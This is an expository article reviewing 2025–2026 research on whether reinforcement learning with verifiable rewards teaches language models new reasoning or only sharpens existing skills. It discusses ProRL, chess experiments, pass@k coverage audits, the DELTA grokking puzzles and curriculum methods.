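One study, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), claims that RL builds new reasoning features. It tracks Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through 58 steps of GRPO using a dictionary of 24,576 features. Each feature gets a score that is high when it responds to many reasoning words and little to other text. Thirteen features scored near zero in the first few checkpoints and clearly above zero by the end.

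The paper describes four of these features. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a boxed answer. A second responds to the openings of structured solutions, such as "Identify the condition", a third to "we can write" before an equation, and a fourth to action words such as "test" and "using". According to the paper, RL built these behaviors from scratch, and reweighting can't explain them because they were absent from the early checkpoints.

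The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The experiments with a single training problem used the same base model, which already put a boxed answer in 60% of its MATH500 responses before any RL. A feature can also score near zero without being missing, either because it is about equally active on reasoning words and other text or because it is tied to a phrase the model seldom writes. If RL makes "we can write" more common, the score can rise without any new internal mechanism. The dictionary is also biased toward what the network does at the end of training, because it was trained on the final checkpoint. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by training their dictionary on every checkpoint.

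The same study also shows that new features don't necessarily bring better reasoning. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on problems of different difficulty. Training on problems the base model failed in all eight attempts produced 35 features unique to that training, compared with 4 for medium-difficulty problems. Yet the copy trained on the hard problems averaged 31.9% on five benchmarks, barely above the base model's 30.9%, while the copy trained on medium problems reached 38.1%. The researchers think many of the 35 features are probably statistical artifacts.

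The thirteen features are better evidence of a change in how the model sets out its solutions than of new reasoning. To show new reasoning, researchers would have to find features that were inactive in the base model on comparable text, remove them from the trained model, and find that it no longer solves problems that were beyond the base model.

### Chess, where every option can be counted

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves and a strong engine can judge each one, whereas nobody can list all the possible next steps in a written proof. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this to study a full training sequence with known data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from Lichess, after removing every game that contained a position from their puzzles. They then used SFT to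 teach the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. These traces contained only moves. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move of the solution was correct.

Shen and colleagues found the probability of a move by sampling 128 reasoning traces for each puzzle and averaging over them. They compared a 50-million-parameter model's policy after SFT with its policy during RL, and sorted the changes into categories. The table shows the three main categories.

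| Change | Correct move before RL | What RL does | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | In the top three | Makes it more probable | Easy puzzles |
| Tail discovery | Outside the top three and below 5% | Raises it into the top three | More frequent on hard puzzles |
| Wrong-mode amplification | Outside the top three | Leaves it there and strengthens the wrong move the model preferred | More frequent on hard puzzles |

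In one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves, but the correct one remained unlikely. Over 750 steps of RL, the correct move became the model's first choice, though a different wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

The test puzzles did not appear in training, so all these changes came from practice on other puzzles. On hard puzzles, that practice sometimes made the correct move more likely and sometimes a wrong one. Shen and colleagues use this mixed effect to explain their pass@k results. RL raised pass@1 in all their runs. Pass@16 also rose for the 20-million-parameter model, but for larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.

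"Discovery" overstates some of these changes. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 attempts 48% of the time, so a pass@k test would often count it as something the model can do. Such a move might also enter the top three just by rising from 4% to 8%. Solving a whole puzzle is a stricter test, because a model finds a solution that needs three moves with a probability of 4% each only about once in 15,600 attempts.

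### A poor fit to simple sharpening

Power sampling came close to RL's accuracy on MATH500, so Shen and colleagues tested whether RL itself changes chess policies by raising probabilities to a fixed power. If it did, then for some exponent α the probability of each move a would follow

π_RL(a) ∝ π_SFT(a)^α.

On a logarithmic scale, this relationship would be a straight line, with each move's log-probability, measured from the average over the legal moves in that position, equal to α times its old value. The best-fitting line accounted for 68% of the variation after 50 steps of RL and 56% after 750 steps, when its slope was 1.13. Even these moderate figures overstate the support for the theory, because a policy that had hardly changed would also lie close to a line with a slope of 1.

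Their other test avoids that problem. It finds the exponent that brings the old policy closest to the new one and measures how much of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them this removes. After 750 steps, the best single exponent was 1.35, and it removed only 17% of the divergence. When each position could have its own exponent, the median reduction was 49%, but it varied widely between positions.

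In the chess test, RL therefore did not sharpen all the move probabilities in the same way. It may still have sharpened the distribution over whole responses, into something like a power distribution over complete reasoning traces. A move's probability is a sum over many traces, and raising each trace's probability to a power doesn't raise that sum to the same power.

### How small changes to tokens can raise a rare move

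Meng and colleagues found that RL mostly reorders likely tokens, and Shen and colleagues found that it can raise the probability of moves that were nearly absent. Both can be true because changes to the probabilities of single choices multiply, as in the earlier ten-step solution. Suppose the right move requires three choices, with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 50%, so the model makes the move 2% of the time. If RL raises those probabilities to 60%, 60% and 80%, the model makes the move 29% of the time, even though every choice could have been among its top three tokens before RL.

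RL narrowed the 50-million-parameter chess model's distribution over moves much more than its distribution over reasoning tokens. Entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, fell from 1.37 to 0.71 for moves but only from 0.54 to 0.49 for reasoning tokens.

The studies also use different cutoffs for what counts as unlikely. Meng and colleagues count a token with a probability of 4% among the plausible candidates if it is the base model's third choice. A chess move with the same probability falls in the tail if three other moves are more likely. Meng and colleagues pool token positions from all their responses, while the discoveries in chess become more frequent on hard puzzles. A model can behave almost as before at most positions and still solve a hard problem in a way that used to be very rare.

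### How much pretraining decides

Shen and colleagues also measured how far the result of RL depends on the model it starts from. They ran RL on 36 pretrained checkpoints in four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, and fitted a joint scaling law:

accuracy = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

Here L is the pretraining loss (the model's error in predicting human games), N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C is the computation spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that computation. f gives the accuracy at C_ref and rises as the loss falls. g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation and grows mainly with the amount of pretraining data and slightly with model size.

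On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the models' ranking by pretraining loss almost matched their ranking by accuracy after RL. The strength of the rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. When Shen and colleagues left out one run and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. It rose to almost 5 points when they left out all runs of the largest model size, so the law is less reliable for models larger than those it was fitted to.

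This strong correlation is expected whether RL only sharpens skills from pretraining or also builds on them, because a better starting model succeeds more often and so gives RL more to reinforce. The 20-million-parameter models are more informative because their RL runs were long enough to estimate where accuracy would level off. Those estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss, so in this set-up more RL could not make up for weak pretraining.

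The best division of computation shifted towards RL as the total budget grew. In the best results for the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share rose from 5% to 32%. Under the fitted law, it rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is best to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is best. These shares maximize pass@1, which sharpening alone could raise. For pass@16, using the same computation for more pretraining often worked better, so the growing share isn't evidence that RL discovers more at larger budgets.

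In a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, checkpoints with more pretraining also improved faster during RL and reached higher accuracy after it. Chess puzzles with a single correct solution are still a narrow test, and the exact percentages probably won't carry over to language. Most of the RL runs ended before accuracy levelled off, so the law can't be used to predict the results of much longer runs.

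## Longer and larger training runs

Yue and colleagues stopped their longest run after 450 steps on 2,000 mathematics problems. RL may need longer and more varied training before it finds anything new. Mingjie Liu and other NVIDIA researchers argued this in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argue that long RL can let a model solve some problems that were "inaccessible under extensive base-model sampling".

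The answer affects how developers spend their computing budgets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, describes a team that cancelled a planned long run after a test on 30 problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 problems and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. This is weak evidence about what a longer run would have done, and the team acknowledged that it had not tried a recipe like ProRL's.

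### What ProRL changed

Extending an ordinary run is not enough. Coverage fell between steps 150 and 450 of Yue and colleagues' run. When NVIDIA simply extended the first stage of its own run, the model's competitive programming scores dropped sharply. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes what the team did instead.

The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to write long chains of reasoning through distillation from DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA trained it on about 136,000 tasks: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 in following instructions. The model could earn partial rewards for programs that passed only some of their tests.

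In long runs, the rollouts in a group often become so similar that GRPO has little to compare. NVIDIA therefore sampled at a high temperature (1.2), gave unlikely tokens more room to gain probability, and skipped questions on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed. It also kept a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001. When progress stalled or test scores fell, the team replaced the reference model with the current one and restarted the optimizer. Training went through eight stages and took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs.

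A penalty that small barely limits where training could end up, but NVIDIA used it to keep training stable and outputs diverse.

Average accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on the logic puzzles. The gain on puzzles overstates how much reasoning improved, because the starting model usually put its answers in a box instead of between the tags the checker required, and so scored badly even on simple arithmetic. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress despite the long training. NVIDIA suggests that the model lacked either core reasoning skills or background knowledge, and that it might need more fine-tuning data before RL could help.

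### Which questions the long run gained and lost

Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's coverage question by question. Four of the eight researchers, including Liu, had also worked on ProRL. They sampled answers from both the trained model and its starting model, up to 8,192 per mathematics question and up to 2,048 for most other questions. They counted a question as preserved if both models solved it at least once, gained if only the trained model did, lost if only the starting model did, and never solved if neither did.

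| Trained model and questions | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 (1.5B), mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5B), other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5B), all | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B), all | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B), all | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |

ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps, gained 48 questions and lost 175 relative to the starting model. The earlier v1 gained 36 and lost 163. Each version solved 2,436 questions in total, compared with 2,563 for the starting model. The two larger models in the table, which NVIDIA trained with a different recipe, gained and lost fewer questions.

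Two rounds of sampling from the same model would also differ on rarely solved questions, but they would produce about as many gains as losses. A split of 48 gains to 175 losses is far too uneven to be chance. Some of the 48 gains may still come from questions the starting model would have solved in another round.

Luck probably explains some of the losses. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 28 of the 30 problems within 8,192 attempts, and ProRL v1 solved 25. But 8,192 blind guesses at an AIME problem would almost certainly include the right answer. The starting model's final answers are also more varied, so it has more chances to be right by accident. On this exam, the entropy of 32 final answers fell from 2.15 before ProRL to 1.24 after it. ProRL's safeguards kept the choice of individual tokens varied, with token entropy rising slightly, but did not stop the final answers from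 converging.

Luck matters less in programming, where ProRL v1 gained 16 problems and lost 37 across three test sets. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it gained 3 questions and lost 26. ProRL's training tasks did not focus on factual recall, so the SimpleQA losses don't show that the training damaged reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether ProRL had moved the model closer to solving the problems it still failed. They measured the perplexity of solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, to olympiad-level problems that neither the starting model nor ProRL had solved. The perplexity rose from 5.98 under the starting model to 9.55 under ProRL, so ProRL was less likely to produce these solutions. ProRL could still be closer to a different solution of its own, and a change in writing style would also raise perplexity, but the result gives no evidence that the model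 would soon solve these problems with more training.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary RLVR made some problems solvable that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. The starting model would probably have solved a few of them if sampled again, as happened in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The paper attributes the overall decline in coverage to overtraining. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's, while restricting them to problems with more successes could lower it. The caveat about resampling doesn't affect this comparison, which suggests that the choice of training problems matters as well as the number of steps.

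### Supervised fine-tuning from the same start

The starting model limits how much coverage training can add, so Wu and colleagues also compared two ways of training the same model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same mathematics dataset, then drew 256 samples per question. On five benchmarks (all but the 2024 AIME), the SFT copy gained 97 questions and lost 46, while the DAPO copy gained 45 and lost 110.

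DAPO did better than SFT with a single attempt on several tests. On Minerva, DAPO's accuracy was 40.8% and SFT's was 36.0%, but with 256 attempts SFT reached 66.9% and DAPO only 55.2%. A model of this size can therefore gain coverage from this dataset. The comparison is unequal, though, because only SFT used written solutions.

### Puzzles where the lead lasts

The audit's 3,404 questions don't include Reasoning Gym, the collection of computer-generated puzzles used for ProRL's logic training. NVIDIA's original argument for new abilities relied heavily on such puzzles, so the count of gains and losses leaves out the tasks most favourable to ProRL. Wu and colleagues tested the Reasoning Gym puzzles separately with pass@k, comparing the starting model with ProRL v1.

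| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Completing rows of digits (arc_1d) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Directing robots to move boxes (boxnet) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
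| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

In graph colouring, the model has to colour a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. On the hard set, ProRL solved 96% of puzzles at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. RL made the model far more reliable at puzzles it could already solve.

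With 20 points, ProRL solved all the puzzles within eight attempts. The starting model solved 41% within 1,024 attempts, 76% within 2,048 and 90% within 4,096, the largest number tested, so it was still behind but catching up quickly. Whether this counts as expansion depends on how many attempts the test allows. The distinction hardly matters to a user, because ProRL needs far fewer attempts.

Boxnet is the best evidence for expansion because ProRL's lead grew with more attempts, from 11 points at 1,024 attempts to 15 at 16,384. On the digit puzzles, its lead narrowed from 23 points at 64 attempts to 11 at 2,048.

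Wu and colleagues propose two explanations for ProRL's lead on these puzzles but don't test which is right. The starting model may have been able to make each move but rarely completed a whole sequence without a mistake. Rewarding complete solutions would then have made it more reliable at combining the moves. Or the starting model may have found good solutions but written them in a form the checker rejected. This is a serious possibility for Boxnet, which requires a precisely structured list.

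They did reduce the effect of format by giving clearer instructions and accepting more ways of writing an answer. For example, the palindrome checker accepted a correct answer even if it had spaces between the letters. Their results are fairer to the starting model than NVIDIA's original scores, in which some of ProRL's apparent discoveries could have been only differences in formatting.

### More attempts instead of more steps

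ProRL eventually stopped improving. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training two copies of the 3,000-step model, one with 16 rollouts per question, as before, and the other with 512.

| Continued training | Time | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 rollouts, 225 more steps | 56 hours | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 rollouts, 535 more steps | 134 hours | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
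| 512 rollouts, 107 more steps | 98 hours | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 rollouts, 191 more steps | 174 hours | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of larger groups by analysing one update to a single choice of token. Sampled tokens always help in their model, because the update raises the correct ones and lowers the wrong ones. Correct tokens that no rollout contains can lose probability. A token with probability p contributes on average

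p²(1 − p)^N

to the part of the update that can do such harm, where N is the number of rollouts. At p = 1%, going from 16 rollouts to 512 makes this contribution about 146 times smaller. The analysis covers one choice in isolation, so it leaves out the damage that training on one question can do to another through shared parameters.

The experiment shows that the plateau came at least partly from the training recipe, since the same model could still improve. But average accuracy rose only one or two points after several days of training, and sharpening can also produce gains of this kind. On some of the harder problems neither copy improved consistently, and Liu and colleagues suggest that even 512 rollouts may be too few.

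### A trillion parameters, trained without examples

A larger pretrained model gives RL more abilities to build on. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied RL without prior SFT, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for any one token. The team sampled 16 answers per question and gradually raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. They used the same KL weight as NVIDIA, 0.0001, and updated the reference model every 400 steps. When they removed the KL penalty from a smaller version with 104 billion parameters, training collapsed.

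After 3,600 steps, the large model averaged 89.1% on the 2024 AIME and 83.3% on the 2025 exam. The smaller model, which was weaker at the start, still scored lower after 5,200 steps, with 71.7% and 63.5%.

Tang and colleagues also tracked pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while average accuracy kept climbing. They interpret this as a "discovery" phase, in which RL extends what the model can solve, followed by a "sharpening" phase, in which RL makes the model more reliable on the problems now within its reach.

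The early rise sets this experiment apart from the runs in which coverage stayed flat or fell. If it reflects problems that the pretrained model almost never solved, it counts as expansion at 1,024 attempts. But early RL also teaches a pretrained model to write out its reasoning, finish its answers and put them between the required tags, and any of these would raise pass@1024 without the model learning any new mathematics. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from new ways of solving problems. The plateau is ambiguous too, because pass@1024 also stops rising when few solvable problems remain unsolved. The team tracked pass@1024 only during early training, so it could have fallen later.

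Elsewhere in the paper, Tang and colleagues write that what a model learned in pretraining is "a rigid upper bound" on what RL can achieve, and that RL can't invent concepts or proof techniques missing from the pretraining data. This seems to contradict the idea of a discovery phase, unless "discovery" means making rarely used abilities accessible. The paper does describe those abilities as dormant. On that reading, RL expands the model's practical reach, in the sense used here, without adding basic skills.

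Their experiments don't establish the rigid bound, however. To test it, researchers would have to remove a technique from the pretraining data and see whether RL could recover it. Comparing a large model with a small one can't settle this, because the two differ in capacity as well as in what they learned.

Another of their results shows that RL can plateau before a model reaches the limit of its capacity. When they fine-tuned the 104-billion-parameter model on solutions from a larger model already trained with RL, it scored 86.2% on the 2024 AIME, about 15 points more than it had reached through its own RL. The smaller model had enough capacity to solve those problems but had not found the solutions by itself.

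### How large RL has become

Commercial runs are now far larger than the ones researchers have examined for coverage. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million rollouts. Raschka, in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, reports more than 30 million for Thinking Machines' model Inkling, and Lambert reports more than 100 million for Beam. Beam's RL took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, over 400 times as many as ProRL, and used newer chips.

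RL has also taken more computing than pretraining in some models. Besides Beam, Lambert lists Inkling 2 Small, from November 2026, for which RL took roughly four times as many GPU-hours as pretraining. He estimated the pretraining figure because the company did not give the number of GPUs. He also cites analysts' estimates that post-training, which includes RL, grew from 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

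Larger runs give RL more chances to find rare successes, so small experiments can't establish the limits of what RL can do. But ProRL v2 covered no more questions than v1, and GPU-hours alone aren't enough to tell whether a model has gained new abilities.

*rl environments and rl for science*, by the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its progress over 18 months came from post-training and RL alone. If that is right, a model's abilities after pretraining are a poor predictor of its eventual performance. But post-training includes more than RL, so this history doesn't show how much RL contributed or whether it added abilities the base model lacked.

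### What counts as the base model now

Whether a model's abilities were "already there" before RL depends on which stage of training counts as the starting point, and modern training has several. Microsoft AI (2026) kept text written by language models out of MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining data as far as it could. It then added a middle stage with extra science, mathematics and programming to prepare the model for RL. Inkling's developers fine-tuned it on responses from other companies' models before RL. Lambert doubts that a true base model still exists because of stages like these.

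Whether RL appears to add new abilities can depend on what training the model has already had. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared different sequences of training from the same pretraining checkpoint. After fine-tuning on written solutions, RL mostly raised pass@1. RL applied directly to the checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The rise in pass@32 doesn't show that the checkpoint couldn't solve the problems before RL, since it might have solved them with more attempts. But the comparison suggests that RL and fine-tuning can produce some of the same improvement, which then appears to come from whichever is applied first.

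ProRL's starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through RL. If DeepSeek-R1 had learned a new method through RL and the smaller model had copied it, a later comparison would count that method as something the "base" model could already do. Wu and colleagues' audit measures what ProRL added to a distilled model, so it can't show what RL has contributed across the whole chain of models.

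The same difficulty affects the most impressive results. In 2026, AI systems proved several long-standing open problems in mathematics. Their training data could not have contained the finished proofs, so the systems as a whole can produce new mathematics. But pretraining, fine-tuning, RL, software tools and large numbers of attempts may all have contributed. To credit RL with a proof, researchers would need to give the model from just before RL the same problem, tools and number of attempts. A proof checker would rule out lucky answers, but a few hundred failures would not show that the earlier model could not have found the proof, because a large system can make far more attempts.

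## Learning tasks the starting model never solves

GRPO gets no signal from a group of rollouts that all fail, so teaching a model a task it always fails requires another source of signal, such as credit for partial success or easier tasks that call for the same method. Encouraging more exploration helps little. In *POPE* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters trained for a long time on problems it mostly could not solve, and it earned some reward on only about 6% of them. With exploration bonuses, the share was about the same, and the outputs became far too random.

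### An invented programming language

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built DELTA, a collection of programming tasks described in *RL Grokking Recipe*, to test whether RL can teach a model a procedure it could not carry out before. Their main example comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots, accepting the right ones and rejecting the others. Each robot carries a tape of colours. A "puller" removes the first colour and routes the robot according to that colour, and a "painter" adds a colour to the end.

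Sun and colleagues invented a text language for the game's diagrams and wrote new puzzles for it. The original solutions existed only as images on old websites, so the pretraining data are very unlikely to contain a program in this language. The prompt explains the whole syntax and includes an example.

In HAS, the most closely studied family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. In one failed attempt, the model planned to build a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the sequence it has matched, which is the right method. But its machine rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, so it could accept only tapes that began with the sequence. The program also left out the keyword that declares a puller. After RL, the model's program for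 the same puzzle returned to an earlier state after a mismatch and kept searching the tape.

The model was already familiar with the idea behind the solution. Textbooks explain how to find a sequence with a finite-state machine, and before RL the model named this method but could not turn it into a working program in a language that was new to it.

### From partial credit to complete solutions

Plain GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed. The model began to improve, but its score levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. A program can earn more partial credit without getting much closer to the rule. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct.

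After this warm-up, Sun and colleagues switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model reached 100% on the test puzzles. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden learning after a long plateau.

The model must have received some signal during the plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle, so 450 steps contained 345,600 attempts. Even a 0.01% success rate would have produced about 35 successes, and GRPO gives a lone success in a group a very high score. The warm-up only had to make such rare successes possible. The rise was probably so fast because one program pattern solves the whole family once the model can adapt it to any sequence.

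A 14-billion-parameter model from another model family showed the same plateau and jump on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also showed it on a related set of puzzles, REGEX, although its performance collapsed when training continued. The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a harder set of puzzles. These require colours at the front of the tape, but painters can only add to the end, so the program has to move every original colour from front to back. Partial credit rose modestly and levelled off, and the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero.

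### How much zero in 128 attempts proves

A model that fails all 128 attempts at a puzzle could still have a success rate as high as 2.3%, by the usual 95% bound. After 8,192 failures, the bound is 0.04%. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how unstable the label "unsolved" is when it rests on few attempts. They tested a mathematics model over a few steps of RL, with 64 attempts at each of 1,024 training problems. In one run, about 120 problems went from unsolved to solved and 116 went from solved to unsolved, which is close to what resampling an unchanged model would produce.

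The evidence from HAS is stronger than the bound for a single puzzle, because the starting model failed on all 100 puzzles. These 12,800 failed attempts imply an average success rate of at most about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. If every puzzle had that rate, the model would still solve 85% of them within 8,192 attempts, so the failures don't prove that it could never solve them. Plain GRPO's failure suggests that the true rate was lower, since at one in 4,300, a run with 768 rollouts per step would have found a success about every five or six steps.

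The jump to 100% is strong evidence that RL, together with the warm-up, expanded what the model could do in practice, whatever the exact starting rate was. On puzzles outside the training set, the model went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, a several-thousandfold increase in its success rate. Another round of sampling can't explain a change this large, and neither can lucky guesses, since a program has to pass every test.

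### What carries over to new variants

The HAS test puzzles used new colour sequences but kept the same rule. To test how far such learning transfers, Sun and colleagues used a different task, in which the model writes a Python program that predicts the position of a polygon bouncing inside a container. The starting model already had some success at this task, so they used the all-or-nothing reward throughout. They trained it on 6,000 simple scenes of six types, such as rotating containers, gravity and several moving objects. Its success rate in training jumped to about 70% around step 200.

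| Test scenes | Success rate after RL |
|---|---|
| New scenes at the training level | 70–85% |
| Same types, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Same types, two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Same types, three levels harder | below 10% |
| Two of the trained types combined | 60–70% |
| Specially arranged scenes with repeating paths | near zero |

Before RL, the model rarely solved the harder scenes and almost never solved the combined ones. Sun and colleagues regard the repeating paths, such as an object that bounces straight up and down forever, as a test of finding a new kind of solution. But a program with fully correct physics would predict these paths too, so the programs that failed on them may have relied on shortcuts that worked only in ordinary scenes.

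### Easier tasks in place of partial credit

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to solve HAS through a curriculum, a planned sequence of tasks. The model trained first on basic puzzles, then on REGEX puzzles, in which the tape must match a repeating pattern, and finally on HAS, which it nearly mastered. Another run replaced REGEX with puzzles in which the model had to read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. These were about as difficult as REGEX, but the model's success rate on HAS stayed low. REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, so the content of the easier tasks mattered as well as their difficulty.

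Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, reached a similar conclusion with a graph puzzle. Ten branches, each ten nodes long, lead out from a centre, and the model has to find the path to a given endpoint. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved the puzzle, and its success rate stayed at zero after training with each of four RL methods. Two of these methods score individual steps by how much each changes the chance of eventual success, which they estimate from further rollouts. If all those rollouts fail, every step gets the same score. DELTA's partial credit doesn't have this problem, because one program can pass more test cases than another even when neither is fully correct.

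When Prakash and Buvanesh added an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, to the training data, a model trained with plain RL learned to solve the large ones as well. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. Other easy graphs didn't help. When the added graphs had two branches, the model learned to explore only two branches before it answered. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer and never learned to backtrack.

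Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain how a mixture of difficulties can work without a planned order. Their theory assumes that the model can already perform each single step and has to learn to carry out L of them in sequence. In a simplified network, the learning signal from such a problem is roughly proportional to

Δ^L (1 − Δ),

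where Δ is the probability of the right step minus that of an unrelated wrong one. The first factor makes long problems almost useless at first. At Δ = 0.5, it is 1/32 for five steps and about 3 in 100 trillion for 45. The second factor shrinks towards zero as the model masters a problem. If the difficulties lie close together, longer problems start to give a useful signal before the shorter ones stop. If they lie far apart, training stalls in between.

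Huang and colleagues tested this on multiplication, rewarding only the exact product. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. In mixtures with small gaps, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the previous one. With large gaps, such as only three, six and nine digits, progress stopped for long periods and accuracy on the longest problems stayed at zero. The theory covers only difficulty that comes from length, but hard problems can also require knowledge or single steps that the model lacks.

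The presence of easier tasks may matter more than their order. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a model first on logic puzzles with two or three characters, then on puzzles with four or five. The model's average accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.8%. Training on both sizes together achieved about three quarters of that gain, reaching 41.2%.

### Solutions from a teacher

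Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the model more direct help in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they use up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. They fine-tune the model on a teacher model's solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, then run GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, their curriculum raised average pass@256 on MATH500 and two years of the AIME by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The table gives the MATH500 results, which depend less on lucky guesses than the AIME results do.

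| Model | Before training, pass@256 | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

The pass@k curves often rose at both small and large k, so the curriculum did more than make the models reliable on problems they could already solve. Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a starting model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved. In ProRL, losses outnumbered gains. However, the 538 cases include 86 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while that model's pass@256 scores imply only 53.

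The starting scores also look too low. With one attempt, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, solved 15.2% of MATH500, while the base model Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7%. Perhaps the token limit cut off many of its answers or the checker could not parse them. If so, part of the gain may come from answers that fit the limit or that the checker can parse.

A more basic problem is that Cai and colleagues compare their method only with the starting models and ordinary RLVR. Their experiment shows that a little teaching combined with RL can extend coverage, but to show how much RL contributed, they would also need to test a model fine-tuned on the same teacher solutions without RL.

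Other methods reveal less of a solution. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), the model gets the beginning of an earlier correct solution and learns through RL to continue it, without training on that opening. The model then also does better on the same problems without the opening. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) describes a curriculum that shortens the teacher's part of the solution whenever the model succeeds with less help. The curriculum doesn't lengthen that part again after a failure, because a model that is improving quickly may soon solve the problem with the same amount of help.

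### How much the designer supplies

This help makes it harder to tell what RL itself contributes. Whoever writes the test cases or picks the intermediate tasks knows something about the solution, and a sceptic can argue that the new ability comes from that knowledge. One reply is that rewards and tasks have always been part of RL. For example, people gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and the condition for winning, and it always had an opponent of its own strength because it played against itself.

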